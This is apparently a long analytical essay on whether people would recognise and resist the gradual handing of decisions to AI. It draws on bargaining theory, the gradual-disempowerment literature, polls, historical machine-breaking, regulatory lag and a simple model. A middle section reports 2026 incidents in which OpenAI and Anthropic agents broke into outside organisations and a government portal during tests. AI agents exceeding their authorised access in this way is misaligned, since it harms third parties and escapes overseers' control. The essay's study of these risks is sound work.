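The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, asks why states fight even when each knows how strong the other is. Fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over, so there is always some agreement that would leave both better off. But a side that is growing stronger can promise the other a fair share, and nothing obliges it to keep that promise once it can take more. A side that expects to grow weaker may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

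Powell works out how fast the balance has to shift. To avoid a fight, the rising side can offer everything there is in the current period, and in later periods whatever remains after it has taken as much as it could then win by fighting. If even that comes to less than the declining side could win by fighting now, the declining side fights. In symbols, this happens when

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

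Here B is the total value of all present and future benefits, and M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what the rising and declining sides could each secure by fighting at time t. The discount factor, δ, is the weight both sides give to the next period compared with this one. The left-hand side measures how much power is about to shift, and the right-hand side is the value saved by not fighting.

The condition is simpler if the winner takes everything, fighting destroys a fraction d of it, and both sides care almost as much about the next period as about this one. If the rising side's chance of winning is about to go up by Δ, the declining side should fight when

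Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose a workforce now has a 90 per cent chance of winning a fight to keep its decisions, delegation will eventually reduce this to 15 per cent, and a fight would destroy a tenth of what is at stake. If the decline takes fifty years, the employer's chance rises by 1.5 percentage points a year. Then Δ(1 − d) is 0.015 × 0.9, or 0.0135, which is far less than 0.1, so the workers have no reason to fight in any year and their chance falls to 15 per cent without a fight. If the decline takes five years, the employer's chance rises by 15 points a year, and Δ(1 − d) is 0.15 × 0.9, or 0.135, which is more than 0.1, so the workers should fight at once.

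These numbers are invented, and changing them can change the conclusion. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the value, the five-year decline gives 0.15 × 0.8, or 0.12, which is less than 0.2, so the workers should give way there too. Even a fast decline therefore provokes a fight only if fighting would destroy fairly little of the value.

The one-year period also matters, because a period in Powell's model is the time between chances to bargain. If the workers could renegotiate every month, they would lose only 1.25 points between meetings even in the fast case, and they could always wait for the next meeting. If they renegotiated every three years, they would lose 45 points between contracts in the fast case and 4.5 in the slow one. Workers who seldom get to bargain therefore have the most reason to fight early, but they may also have to wait longest for the chance.

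Powell discusses a version of the problem that is closer to delegation, in which the sides bargain over something that is itself a source of strength. Territory can be like this, since a state that gives up some of its land becomes less able to defend the rest. In a model by the political scientist James Fearon, the two sides never fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in strength, because the rising side always asks for just as much as the other will give up without a war. A sudden shift in strength, such as when one side loses an important mountain pass, can start a war. Powell calculates that the shift has to be at least d / (1 − d), where d is the share of the value that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a tenth of the value, that is about 11 percentage points.

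Caseworkers who hand over the ranking of claims likewise become less able to insist on ranking them later. If this happens a little at a time, the theory predicts that they will give way each time. They are more likely to resist if a single decision, such as closing the programme that trains people to sort claims by hand, would take away a lot of their bargaining power. A county could make that decision in the second year of a fast change or the thirtieth year of a slow one, so the size of the largest step may matter more to whether caseworkers resist than the average speed of change.

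Powell's result cannot show whether noticing leads to resistance, because everyone in these models already knows how power is shifting. The models also treat each side as a single actor with one interest. Powell relaxes this assumption for one side and finds that leaders may start a war their country would do better to avoid, because fighting improves their chances of staying in power. Leaders could also avoid a fight for selfish reasons. For example, a county director whose budget improves with every empty post has little reason to fight on her staff's behalf.

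Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this kind of theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the underlying problem that the stronger side cannot commit to keeping its promises. The objection seems even more serious for AI, because soldiers can destroy an army or occupy a mountain pass, but workers who win a strike get only a new promise from an employer who will have a better AI system next year.

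### Would people notice and coordinate?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a longer version of their conference paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider the objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer, "Not necessarily." People might use the government and public opinion to protect their place in the economy. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profits on influencing both, and if they succeed they will have more to spend next time.

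Remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People would then depend for money on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. This is Powell's problem again, because the government would be promising to keep paying citizens it needed less each year. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that limit AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting round it, and because countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. They also think AI could eventually let a state predict unrest and suppress it before it had any effect.

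The first part of this argument has some support. In a December 2025 poll of likely US voters, 81 per cent of Democrats and independents and 74 per cent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025). Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for regulation, published the poll, and people tend to agree with statements of that sort. But there was also a contest in Congress, where Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Senate rejected it, and a few months later a Republican congressman introduced a temporary version. So the opponents of regulation kept trying, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but their first attempt failed.

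Police officers and soldiers are still people who can refuse orders, so the argument about unrest applies to the future and cannot explain a failure to protest now. If anything, people who accept the argument have a reason to protest sooner, while protest still works.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, replies to Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He objects that all the feedback in their account makes matters worse, and that people in it slide towards catastrophe with little opposition. In his view, people interpret what is happening to them, and a shared interpretation can give them a common identity and a goal. Marx's account of conflict between workers and capitalists, for instance, inspired movements that set out to win it. Jedlička imagines a similar conflict over AI, between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people who have lost work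 or independence to it. He also draws on the psychology of *reactance*, the urge people feel to restore a freedom they think they are losing.

Jedlička adds that people can react to what they expect AI to do. His "social singularity" is the point at which these reactions become strong enough to redirect AI itself, possibly before the technology has had the effects people fear. A fast change could easily be over by the time people organised if they resisted only after losing their influence, but they could start earlier if a forecast is enough to mobilise them.

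He makes a good case that Kulveit and colleagues left something out, but he doesn't show that resistance would be strong enough or early enough. Some of his mechanisms could produce either resistance or acceptance. He writes that reactance may lead some people to reject AI systems that manage their lives, while others come to prefer them. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest breaks out without warning. If that unrest came after the point of no easy return, it would confirm his view of human nature but wouldn't help people recover what they had lost.

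### The machine-breakers

Jedlička's main historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines from 1830. He concedes that such revolts often had only a short-lived effect. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and textile production continued to mechanise.

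Wages and hunger seem to have mattered more in both revolts than how new the machines were or how quickly they had arrived, so neither is a clear case of people resisting a fast change. In Nottinghamshire the Luddites attacked stocking frames, a type of knitting machine that was already more than two hundred years old. They objected to employers who used the frames to make cheap goods with untrained workers. Threshing machines had been spreading for decades before 1830, when the labourers attacked them after two poor harvests.

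The labourers may have been the more successful of the two. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, whom Jedlička cites, concluded that threshing machines did not return on the same scale. A threshing machine took away the winter work that labourers relied on, and it stood in a barn where they could find it. Caseworkers who wanted to break a ranking system would have no machine within reach, because the software runs on computers that may be hundreds of miles away.

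### Accepting a tolerable loss

People might also notice and understand that they are losing control, yet mostly accept it. AI systems could bring better medicine and cheaper services long before anyone misses the influence they have given up. Where change feels too quick, people will probably pass laws to slow it down, but they may not insist on stopping it. Their influence would then keep shrinking at a rate they could tolerate. If they lost 10 per cent of their remaining influence each year, they would have half left after about seven years. Slowing the loss to 2 per cent a year would delay that point to about 34 years.

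One objection is that people can retrain AI systems but not settlers, so if a system were taking too much influence for itself, somebody would offer a more obedient one. But people may lack the patience to wait for a perfectly obedient system and settle for one that is good enough. Much of the loss also doesn't depend on disobedience. Replacing the ranking system in the benefits office with a more obedient one, for example, would leave the caseworkers with just as little to decide.

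### What people tell pollsters

Americans have noticed that AI is changing quickly, and most think it is moving too fast. In an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 per cent said it was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. In an earlier YouGov poll for The Economist, 71 per cent thought it too fast, according to TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*. In a Quinnipiac University survey, 51 per cent said AI was developing faster than they had expected.

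But they were saying much the same three years ago. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported that in August 2023, 72 per cent of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but the share of people who object to the pace does not seem to have risen much, if at all. The pollsters asked different questions of different groups, so a modest rise could be hard to see. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* gives clearer evidence of growing worry. It reports that 63 per cent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, up 7 points in two years.

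AI use grew nearly as much in a quarter of that time. In the same Fox poll, 48 per cent of voters used AI at least once a month, up 6 points in six months. A worker who is alone in refusing to use AI may fall behind her colleagues without slowing its adoption. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that more workers expect AI to make their own jobs easier than harder, even though they tend to expect fewer jobs overall. Each worker can therefore have a good reason to accept a change that all of them would rather stop, and noticing it sooner doesn't remove that reason.

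Many people also object to a change they have hardly felt. In January 2026, 6 in 10 voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, but 53 per cent said it had not made much difference to their own lives, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). A further 26 per cent said it had helped them and 20 per cent said it had harmed them. Jedlička could take this as a sign that people react to what they expect. But a worry that comes mostly from the news may fade when the coverage stops, and it gives people little idea what to resist at work.

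If memory of the old ways drove the opposition, older people should be more opposed than younger ones, but poll results are mixed. In January 2026, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that AI use was moving too fast, but a month earlier those under 30 had been more likely to favour a slower pace. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60, while CBS News found that views did not closely follow age. Almost every adult can remember life before generative AI, so perhaps age makes little difference to this memory.

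Published polls could help people reach the third stage of recognition, at which they know that others read the change as they do, by showing them that most of the country shares their unease. People agree much less on what to do. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28 per cent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Few people in the Associated Press-NORC poll thought that either party was better at handling AI. Politicians would normally try to win the votes of such a large uneasy majority, but it is harder to do that with a policy when voters are so divided over who should carry it out.

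### Jobs, power bills and decisions

People who think AI is moving too fast may be worried about their jobs, their electricity bills or AI escaping its makers' control, none of which is quite the same as losing decisions to AI. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to protect workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night, and that he could do nothing to control it. He has noticed the threat and expects it to harm him, but he sees no way to resist, a response that reactance theory does not predict.

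Protecting jobs would sometimes keep people making the decisions too. If the county had to keep its caseworkers, somebody in the office would still know how to rank claims. But the county could also keep every caseworker and have them approve whatever the system recommends, and their union might consider that a victory.

About 8 in 10 people in the same poll also wanted the government to make sure that AI stays under human control. Many of them may have been thinking of accidents, or of the film *The Terminator*, which the truck driver mentioned, so their answers may not show opposition to delegation. These people would rightly be alarmed if a system broke out of its test environment, but not if one quietly ranked claims as its managers had asked, though the ranking might do more to reduce the caseworkers' influence.

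TechRadar reports that four in five Americans would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI agent was their direct boss, which is the poll result closest to the question of delegation. They seem to dislike the transfer of authority itself. However, the poll asked about an AI that is already the boss, and hardly anyone will encounter the change in that form. A human supervisor might first use AI to draw up the rota, then to assess performance, and then to decide whom to promote. Her staff would still have a human boss at every step, so they might never face the choice the poll described.

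Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, have provoked some of the most determined local opposition. TechRadar attributes this to their heavy use of water and power and the strain on local infrastructure, which raise people's bills. The Los Angeles Times notes that data centres have become prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterm elections. They are easy to organise against because, like a threshing machine or a settler's fence, a data centre is a physical target in a known place. Neighbours can also attend the meeting where officials decide whether to approve it.

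A town that blocks a data centre does little to stop its own county from delegating decisions to AI, since the county can use computers in another state. If enough towns did the same, computing would become scarcer and more expensive, and delegation might slow everywhere. But a company could win the town over by paying for its own electricity, as President Trump has urged technology companies to do. That would address the complaint about bills without changing which decisions AI makes.

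The American screenwriters' strike of 2023 is probably the best example of people fighting over decisions themselves. Jedlička mentions it among other protests, including hunger strikes and attempts to corrupt AI training data. The Writers Guild of America struck for nearly five months. Pay was a central issue, but the union also won rules that prevent studios from treating AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. The strike began about five months after ChatGPT launched, when studios had delegated very little writing to AI. The writers acted much as Powell's theory recommends, fighting while the studios still needed them.

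They also had advantages that most people lack. They already belonged to a strong union, they could stop production, and their three-year contract happened to expire in May 2023. If it had expired in 2022, they could not have bargained over these rules until 2025, by which time AI systems could write much better scripts. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers were. That is some reason for optimism about doctors or programmers, but less so about claimants at the benefits office, who have no union and may never meet one another.

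Some of the pressure for a slowdown has come from the industry. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress. His proposal was about developing new models, but an office could keep handing over decisions to existing models for years, as most organisations have yet to make much use of them. Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and the Associated Press reported that he vowed that September never to "stifle" it. Two-thirds of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

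Even so, many voters share his concern about China. CBS News found that most Americans want the country to develop AI faster than China, but most also want AI development to slow down. Very few want to stop it completely. A government could satisfy many of these people by delaying the most powerful new models for a year or two, and they might then feel that their resistance had worked. If offices kept handing over decisions in the meantime, the public would have slowed the displacement, and the smaller losses each year would give people less reason to fight them.

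## Can institutions and norms respond quickly enough?

People who recognise their displacement and want to resist it still need a law, a contract or a shared habit to change. The argument that speed hurts assumes that such changes take some minimum time, however obvious the threat. Ordinary legislation takes years, but much of that time seems to be spent reaching agreement, and governments have sometimes passed laws within days once they agreed. Implementing a law is harder to speed up, especially if it requires hiring and training people.

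### Why responses come late

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called the delay *cultural lag*. He argued that machines and other material things usually change first, while laws and customs suited to the old conditions persist for years. His main example was compensation for injured workers. Under the common law, an injured worker had to sue his employer for negligence, which worked well enough when most people farmed or used hand tools and accidents were few. By 1870 some 3.5 million American men worked in manufacturing, trade and transport, and Ogburn estimated that about 3,500 of them might have died in accidents that year. But no state had a workers' compensation law in force before 1910, a lag he put at about half a century.

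Writing such a law need not have taken American states half a century, because they could have copied Germany's 1884 law. Once a few states acted, most of the others followed quickly. Five had laws in force at the beginning of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 42 of the 48 by January 1922. Ogburn blamed the delay partly on most state legislatures meeting only every two years. He also pointed out that only workers felt the need for the change, while society as a whole had to make it. Claimants at the benefits office have the same difficulty, because most voters will never apply for housing support.

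According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked cultural lag as subjective, though the idea stayed popular into the 1950s. Ogburn's estimate of a half-century lag depends on his judgement that states should have acted between 1850 and 1870. Any estimate of the lag in responding to AI will also depend on a judgement about when the response was due.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained in 1980 why it is hard for governments to act sooner, which Ogburn's account might suggest they should do. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling) quotes him as saying that by the time they do know, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example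 of the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now everyone knows about the pollution, but so much else depends on cars that they are hard to change. A county's budget, appointments and software contract could similarly come to depend on its ranking system.

Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that people can't judge how much to spend on it if they can't predict the harm. His objection is weaker in the benefits office, where the county can calculate the cost of keeping five caseworkers to sort claims by hand and has a fair idea of what it would lose without them. The county may still decide not to pay for them, particularly if other counties have stopped doing so.

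Legal scholars call a related difficulty the *pacing problem*. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) presents evidence that legislatures, regulators and courts have slowed down while technology has accelerated. A law can also be out of date soon after it passes. The US Congress once tied pollution deadlines to a fixed ozone standard, although the same statute required regulators to keep revising that standard. In AI, for example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, but developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing when it answers a question (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

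*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to AI, noting that many risks become apparent only after wide deployment. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European AI policy, most respondents expected AI to outpace governments over the next decade. One disagreed, writing that the lag of law behind innovation was "not universally true" and citing European laws that do not depend on a particular technology.

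European data protection law partly supports this respondent. Since 1995 it has restricted important decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing, so Europe had a rule about delegation decades before AI agents existed. Courts can also extend such rules to new cases, as the EU's Court of Justice did in 2023 when it held that a company producing credit scores can itself be making an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the scores. However, a county might escape the rule by having a caseworker click "accept" on each recommendation, and the most common form of delegation may look much like that.

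*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of regulation and finds that it often lagged behind a technology at first but was effective later. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started cleaning them up. As the number of cars grew, campaigners found it easier to show that pollution mattered, and engineers found cheaper ways to reduce it. The article lists AI among the harder cases, because the term covers many activities with different risks.

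It also warns that catching up works only if the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. Delegation may not meet this condition, because people who delegate decisions can lose the skill and standing they need to take them back. Air pollution, by contrast, doesn't usually make regulators worse at regulating. A county that waits until the problem is obvious may have a stronger case for change but fewer people able to carry it out.

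### How long did Europe's AI law take?

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force three years and three months later, but most of its duties did not yet apply. Its duties for high-risk uses of AI were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), The National Law Review reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

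| Date | Stage of the AI Act | AI use at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | ChatGPT is 19 months away |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 40% of American adults have used generative AI |
| August 2026 | Powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models begin | 22% of US firms use AI; Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses, including decisions on public benefits | Not yet known |
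| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | Not yet known |

The figures for AI use are American, and only the one for Anthropic comes close to measuring delegation. The table still shows how much can change while a legislature deliberates. It also shows that the duties most relevant to delegation, including human oversight of systems that decide who is eligible for benefits, are among the last to apply. Suppose a European benefits office with forty caseworkers began using a ranking system when the Commission proposed the Act, and 15 per cent of the remaining original staff left each year. By December 2027, only about 14 of the original forty would still be there.

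The Act mostly addresses safety and people's rights. It was not a response to displacement, and few of its supporters had recognised displacement in the sense meant here. Its history shows how long the EU took once it had decided to act. The full response lag would also include any time people spent persuading officials to propose a law.

Some of this delay was deliberate, to give companies time to comply and experts time to write technical standards. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, but after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, lawmakers could add such rules to a bill they were already negotiating. Those rules became enforceable less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

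The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, roughly a fifth of the time the original Act took, though it was a much smaller law and a deadline was approaching. It also introduced bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, so the EU can add restrictions quickly as well as delay them.

American states can pass laws without the agreement of 27 national governments, but their laws can also take time to have an effect. Audits under Illinois's AI law, SB 315, don't start until 2028. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research kept rising at its 2026 rate, Claude would be leading nearly all of it by then. Even at half that rate, its share would rise substantially before the first audit.

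### How long does it take to find out?

An institution can't respond until somebody finds out what happened. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems with bodies, distinguishes delays in observing a change from delays in institutions' response and in helping the people it harms. It proposes measuring the observation delay by how long reports take to arrive. Two incidents involving OpenAI in 2026 give some idea of how much this delay can vary.

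Between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their abilities, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. By 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, OpenAI had found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The public disclosure probably helped, because it gave people a reason to look for the source.

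The other incident took much longer to become known. OpenAI agents gained access to an Australian government portal in June, but OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September. Anthropic has had similar delays. On 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported, it disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

These cases are too few to give a typical delay, and companies may never have discovered other incidents. They also all involved a system entering somewhere it shouldn't have. When a county lets its ranking system decide more claims, managers have usually approved each step, so there is no break-in to trace and nobody has to file a report. A victim of an attack may notice within hours that something is wrong, but a claimant can't tell from a refusal letter whether a caseworker considered the decision carefully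 or nobody read it, because the letter is the same either way.

### Can a shock speed up the response?

Governments can act much faster in a crisis. During the American banking panic of March 1933, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day. New Zealand's parliament banned most semi-automatic weapons less than four weeks after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March 2020, and it became law six days later. If institutions have a minimum response time, it is evidently much shorter than the years they usually take.

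Such speed depends partly on preparation. Officials had drafted much of the American banking law before the new president took office, which is one reason Congress could pass it in a day. A county could also prepare by deciding what it would do if its ranking system failed and by keeping some people who could take over.

Emergency laws can also be hasty. Marchant and colleagues list temporary laws as one remedy for the pacing problem, since an expiry date forces lawmakers to review them once they know more. But their book notes that legislatures often renew such laws without much thought.

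Passing a law is only part of a response. New Zealand's buy-back of banned guns ran until December, eight months after the vote to ban them. A county council could vote in one evening to return all claims to human caseworkers, but training forty caseworkers would take much longer. For delegation, the shortest possible response time is therefore mostly the time needed to rebuild lost staff and skills, which grows as more people leave or fall out of practice.

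AI companies have also reacted quickly to shocks. On 18 August, about four weeks after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents, OpenAI said that it had paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause within five days.

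None of this required a legislature, and the companies could stop without rebuilding anything. *Social Control of Technological Risks* helps explain why research is comparatively easy to pause. Researchers often work in small networks whose members know one another, and funders can attach conditions to their work. Biologists accepted a moratorium on some genetic experiments in the 1970s while they assessed the danger. Like those biologists, the people who train the most powerful AI models work in a few places. But millions of offices use the models, and most could continue delegating while training was paused.

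### Would delegation produce a shock?

Australia has already had a scandal over automated welfare decisions, although the system used a simple formula rather than AI. From 2016 the government calculated many welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, and staff checked the results much less than before. This produced false debts for people whose earnings had varied. Recipients were complaining publicly by early 2017, but the government kept relying on the averages alone until November 2019. The next year it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

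The Robodebt scheme is evidence that handing over decisions can produce a visible crisis, but also that the response can take a long time after people have noticed. Nearly three years passed between the first public outcry and the end of the practice, even though the letters demanded money from people who had good reason to object. The recipients had little political power, and many could not easily prove what they had earned years before.

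People were angry mainly because the debts were wrong. If the formula had been accurate, far fewer would have complained that a machine had replaced an official's judgement. A scandal caused by errors may therefore lead institutions to improve the software but still let it make the decisions. A reliable ranking system might never cause a scandal, even if it left caseworkers little to decide.

Fast delegation could make a shock more likely. Suppose 1,000 offices delegate their decisions, and each has one serious failure in the process. If this takes fifty years, there are on average 20 failures a year, which newspapers might treat as unrelated local stories. If it takes five years, there are 200 a year, and somebody will probably connect them. Many offices may also buy the same system, so that one fault affects all of them at once. The chance of a shock is a better argument for fast delegation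 than the hope that people will notice each small step, but it depends on serious failures happening.

Ogburn thought that as technology changed faster, the lags in society's response might accumulate until it made many adjustments at once, in something like a revolution. The workers' compensation laws passed with less drama, but they too spread rapidly after a long delay. Caseworkers can't count on a similar late response, because American workers were still in the factories and able to strike when the laws arrived, while caseworkers who waited that long would have retired.

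### How fast do norms change?

People may also resist delegation without a new law, if they come to think it wrong to send a refusal that nobody has read. Some opinions have changed quickly by historical standards. In Gallup polls, support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 70 per cent in 2021, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. But at that rate, support for a new norm would rise only about 9 points during a five-year handover.

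Norms can change much faster once enough people openly commit to a new one. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied ten online groups of about 20 to 30 people. Members repeatedly met in pairs and tried to agree on a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if their answers matched and lost some if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced people who always used a different name, whatever their partners said.

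These committed people failed to change the name when they made up less than about a quarter of a group, but at about a quarter or more they succeeded, and most of the others switched. In one case, a single extra person made the difference. This would help explain why a norm can seem fixed for years and then change suddenly, and why a poll taken shortly before the change could give little sign of it.

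By this rule, ten determined caseworkers could change the habits of an office of forty. But the participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, apart from wanting to match their partners, whereas a caseworker who insists on reading every file has to work longer, and her manager can order her to stop. In the researchers' model, it also takes a larger committed minority to change the minds of people who take more past encounters into account. Memories of the old office might therefore help staff keep a norm of careful reading, but years of accepting the system's rankings could make that norm harder to restore.

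Nothing in the experiment favours those who want to keep people in charge. Ten enthusiasts who accept every AI recommendation could also persuade the rest, and would probably find it easier because their approach saves work and managers are likely to reward it. If norms change quickly, an office could lose the habit of checking long before anyone proposed a rule to protect it.

Official decisions can help people see what others think. Tankard and Paluck (2017), in *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes*, surveyed Americans before and after the court's 2015 ruling in favour of same-sex marriage. People soon believed that public support was growing, but their own attitudes did not change detectably. A ruling that officials must read every refusal might similarly help caseworkers who already dislike automatic decisions realise that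 others share their view. This could happen within weeks, well before the county had hired anyone to read the refusals.

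## Is there a speed at which recognition comes in time?

If people tend to miss slow change and institutions tend to respond too late to fast change, there may be speeds in between at which people both recognise displacement and stop it. A small model illustrates when such speeds exist. Its constants are invented and have not been fitted to data.

### The model

Suppose a society hands *v* percentage points of its decisions to AI each year. People compare the present with a baseline, and the baseline drifts towards the present as they forget. Each year they lose a fraction 1/*T* of the gap between the two, where *T* is the length of their memory in years. If *F* is the change they feel, delegation adds *v* to it each year and forgetting removes *F*/*T*:

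d*F*/d*t* = *v* − *F*/*T*

Starting from no delegation, the felt change after *t* years is

*F* = *vT*(1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))

The felt change can never exceed *vT*, however much people have handed over, because by then they forget as much each year as they lose. Suppose recognition comes when the felt change reaches a threshold *h*. This happens at

*t* = −*T* ln(1 − *h*/(*vT*))

and never happens if *vT* is at or below *h*. An effective response then takes *b* more years. It has to be complete before delegation reaches *D* points, the point of no easy return, which takes *D*/*v* years.

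The table uses a threshold of 20 points, a point of no easy return at 80 points, a response lag of 10 years and a memory of 30 years.

| Points delegated a year | Years until recognition | Points delegated by then | Years until response is complete | Years until point of no easy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | – | never | 160 |
| 0.7 | 91 | 64 | 101 | 114 |
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 22 | 40 |
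| 5 | 4 | 21 | 14 | 16 |
| 8 | 3 | 21 | 13 | 10 |
| 16 | 1 | 20 | 11 | 5 |

With these constants, people respond in time only if delegation increases by between about 0.7 and 5.9 points a year. At 0.5 points a year, they never recognise the change. At 2 points, they complete their response after 22 years, within the 40 available. At 16 points, they recognise the change within about 15 months, but completing their response takes 11 years in all and they have only 5.

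Forgetting sets the lower limit, slightly above *h*/*T*. The response lag sets the upper limit, slightly below (*D* − *h*)/*b*, or 6 points a year.

Faster delegation helps over only a small part of this range. The time between recognition and the point of no easy return peaks at 48 years when delegation proceeds at about 0.9 points a year. Higher speeds shorten it, although people can still respond in time at up to 5.9 points a year.

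A shorter memory can close the range altogether. If *T* is 5 years, which is closer to how fast people's sense of normal weather seems to shift, no speed is timely. The best one, about 5.3 points a year, misses by nearly two years. In general, some speed is timely only if

*b* < *T*[*D*/*h* − 1 − ln(*D*/*h*)]

which here means that the response lag must be less than about 1.6 times the length of memory. A faster response can therefore make up for a short memory. With a 5-year memory and a 2-year lag, the timely range runs from about 4 to 29 points a year. With a 30-year memory and the same 2-year lag, the upper limit is about 30.

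If people had perfect memories, they would recognise the change after *h*/*v* years and have (*D* − *h*)/*v* years left to respond. Doubling the speed would halve that time. In this model, then, speed can help only if memories fade. A society that kept and used good records would always do better with slower delegation.

Mathematicians have studied similar speed limits in nature. *Rate-Induced Tipping* (2021) describes systems that can adapt to a change of any size if it comes slowly enough, but fail to keep up above a critical rate. Some plants and animals may be unable to migrate as fast as the climate is changing. A society above the upper limit in the small model is in much the same position, but the model also has a lower limit, because people have to notice the change before they start to adapt.

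### If delegation speeds up or pauses

The model assumes steady growth, but early growth in a new technology often accelerates. Suppose people begin by delegating 1 point and the total doubles every two years. People with a 30-year memory recognise the change after 9 years, and the total reaches 80 points after 12.6. That leaves less than 4 years to respond, because going from 20 points to 80 takes only two doublings. Steady growth over the same period would leave about 9 years. But accelerating change is also harder to forget, and even people with a 5-year memory would recognise it after about 10 years.

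Growth in delegation could also stop for a while, though *Why do we need social singularity?* cites a model of self-improving AI that assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Whether a pause would help people respond depends on when it comes. If delegation were growing by 2 points a year and the growth stopped for 10 years after year 10, people would begin to get used to what they had already lost, and would recognise the change 13 years later than otherwise. The pause would postpone the point of no easy return by only 10 years, so they would have 3 fewer years to respond. If the pause came after recognition, they would have 10 more years to respond.

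People may also be able to slow delegation before they have a full response ready. At 8 points a year, they recognise the change with about 59 points left, which would last a little over 7 years. If they could halve the speed at once, they would have nearly 15 years, more than the 10 they need. The upper limit of 5.9 points a year is therefore too strict for a society that can take temporary measures quickly.

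### If people have different thresholds

A model that gives everyone the same threshold leaves out much of what makes collective action unpredictable. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others have. One needs nobody else, one needs 1 other person, one needs 2, and so on up to 99. The person who needs nobody else breaks a window, the person who needs 1 other joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the person who needed 1 other now needs 2, only one person riots, although the two crowds are almost identical.

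Granovetter expresses this as an equation. If *r*(*t*) is the share of people who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) is now the share whose threshold is *x* or lower, then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)]

Suppose the 100 people's thresholds are normally distributed with a mean of 25. Under the equation, only about 4 people ever join if the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone does if it is 13. Two workforces that felt the same loss on average could therefore respond very differently, and a survey of their opinions would probably not show which would act.

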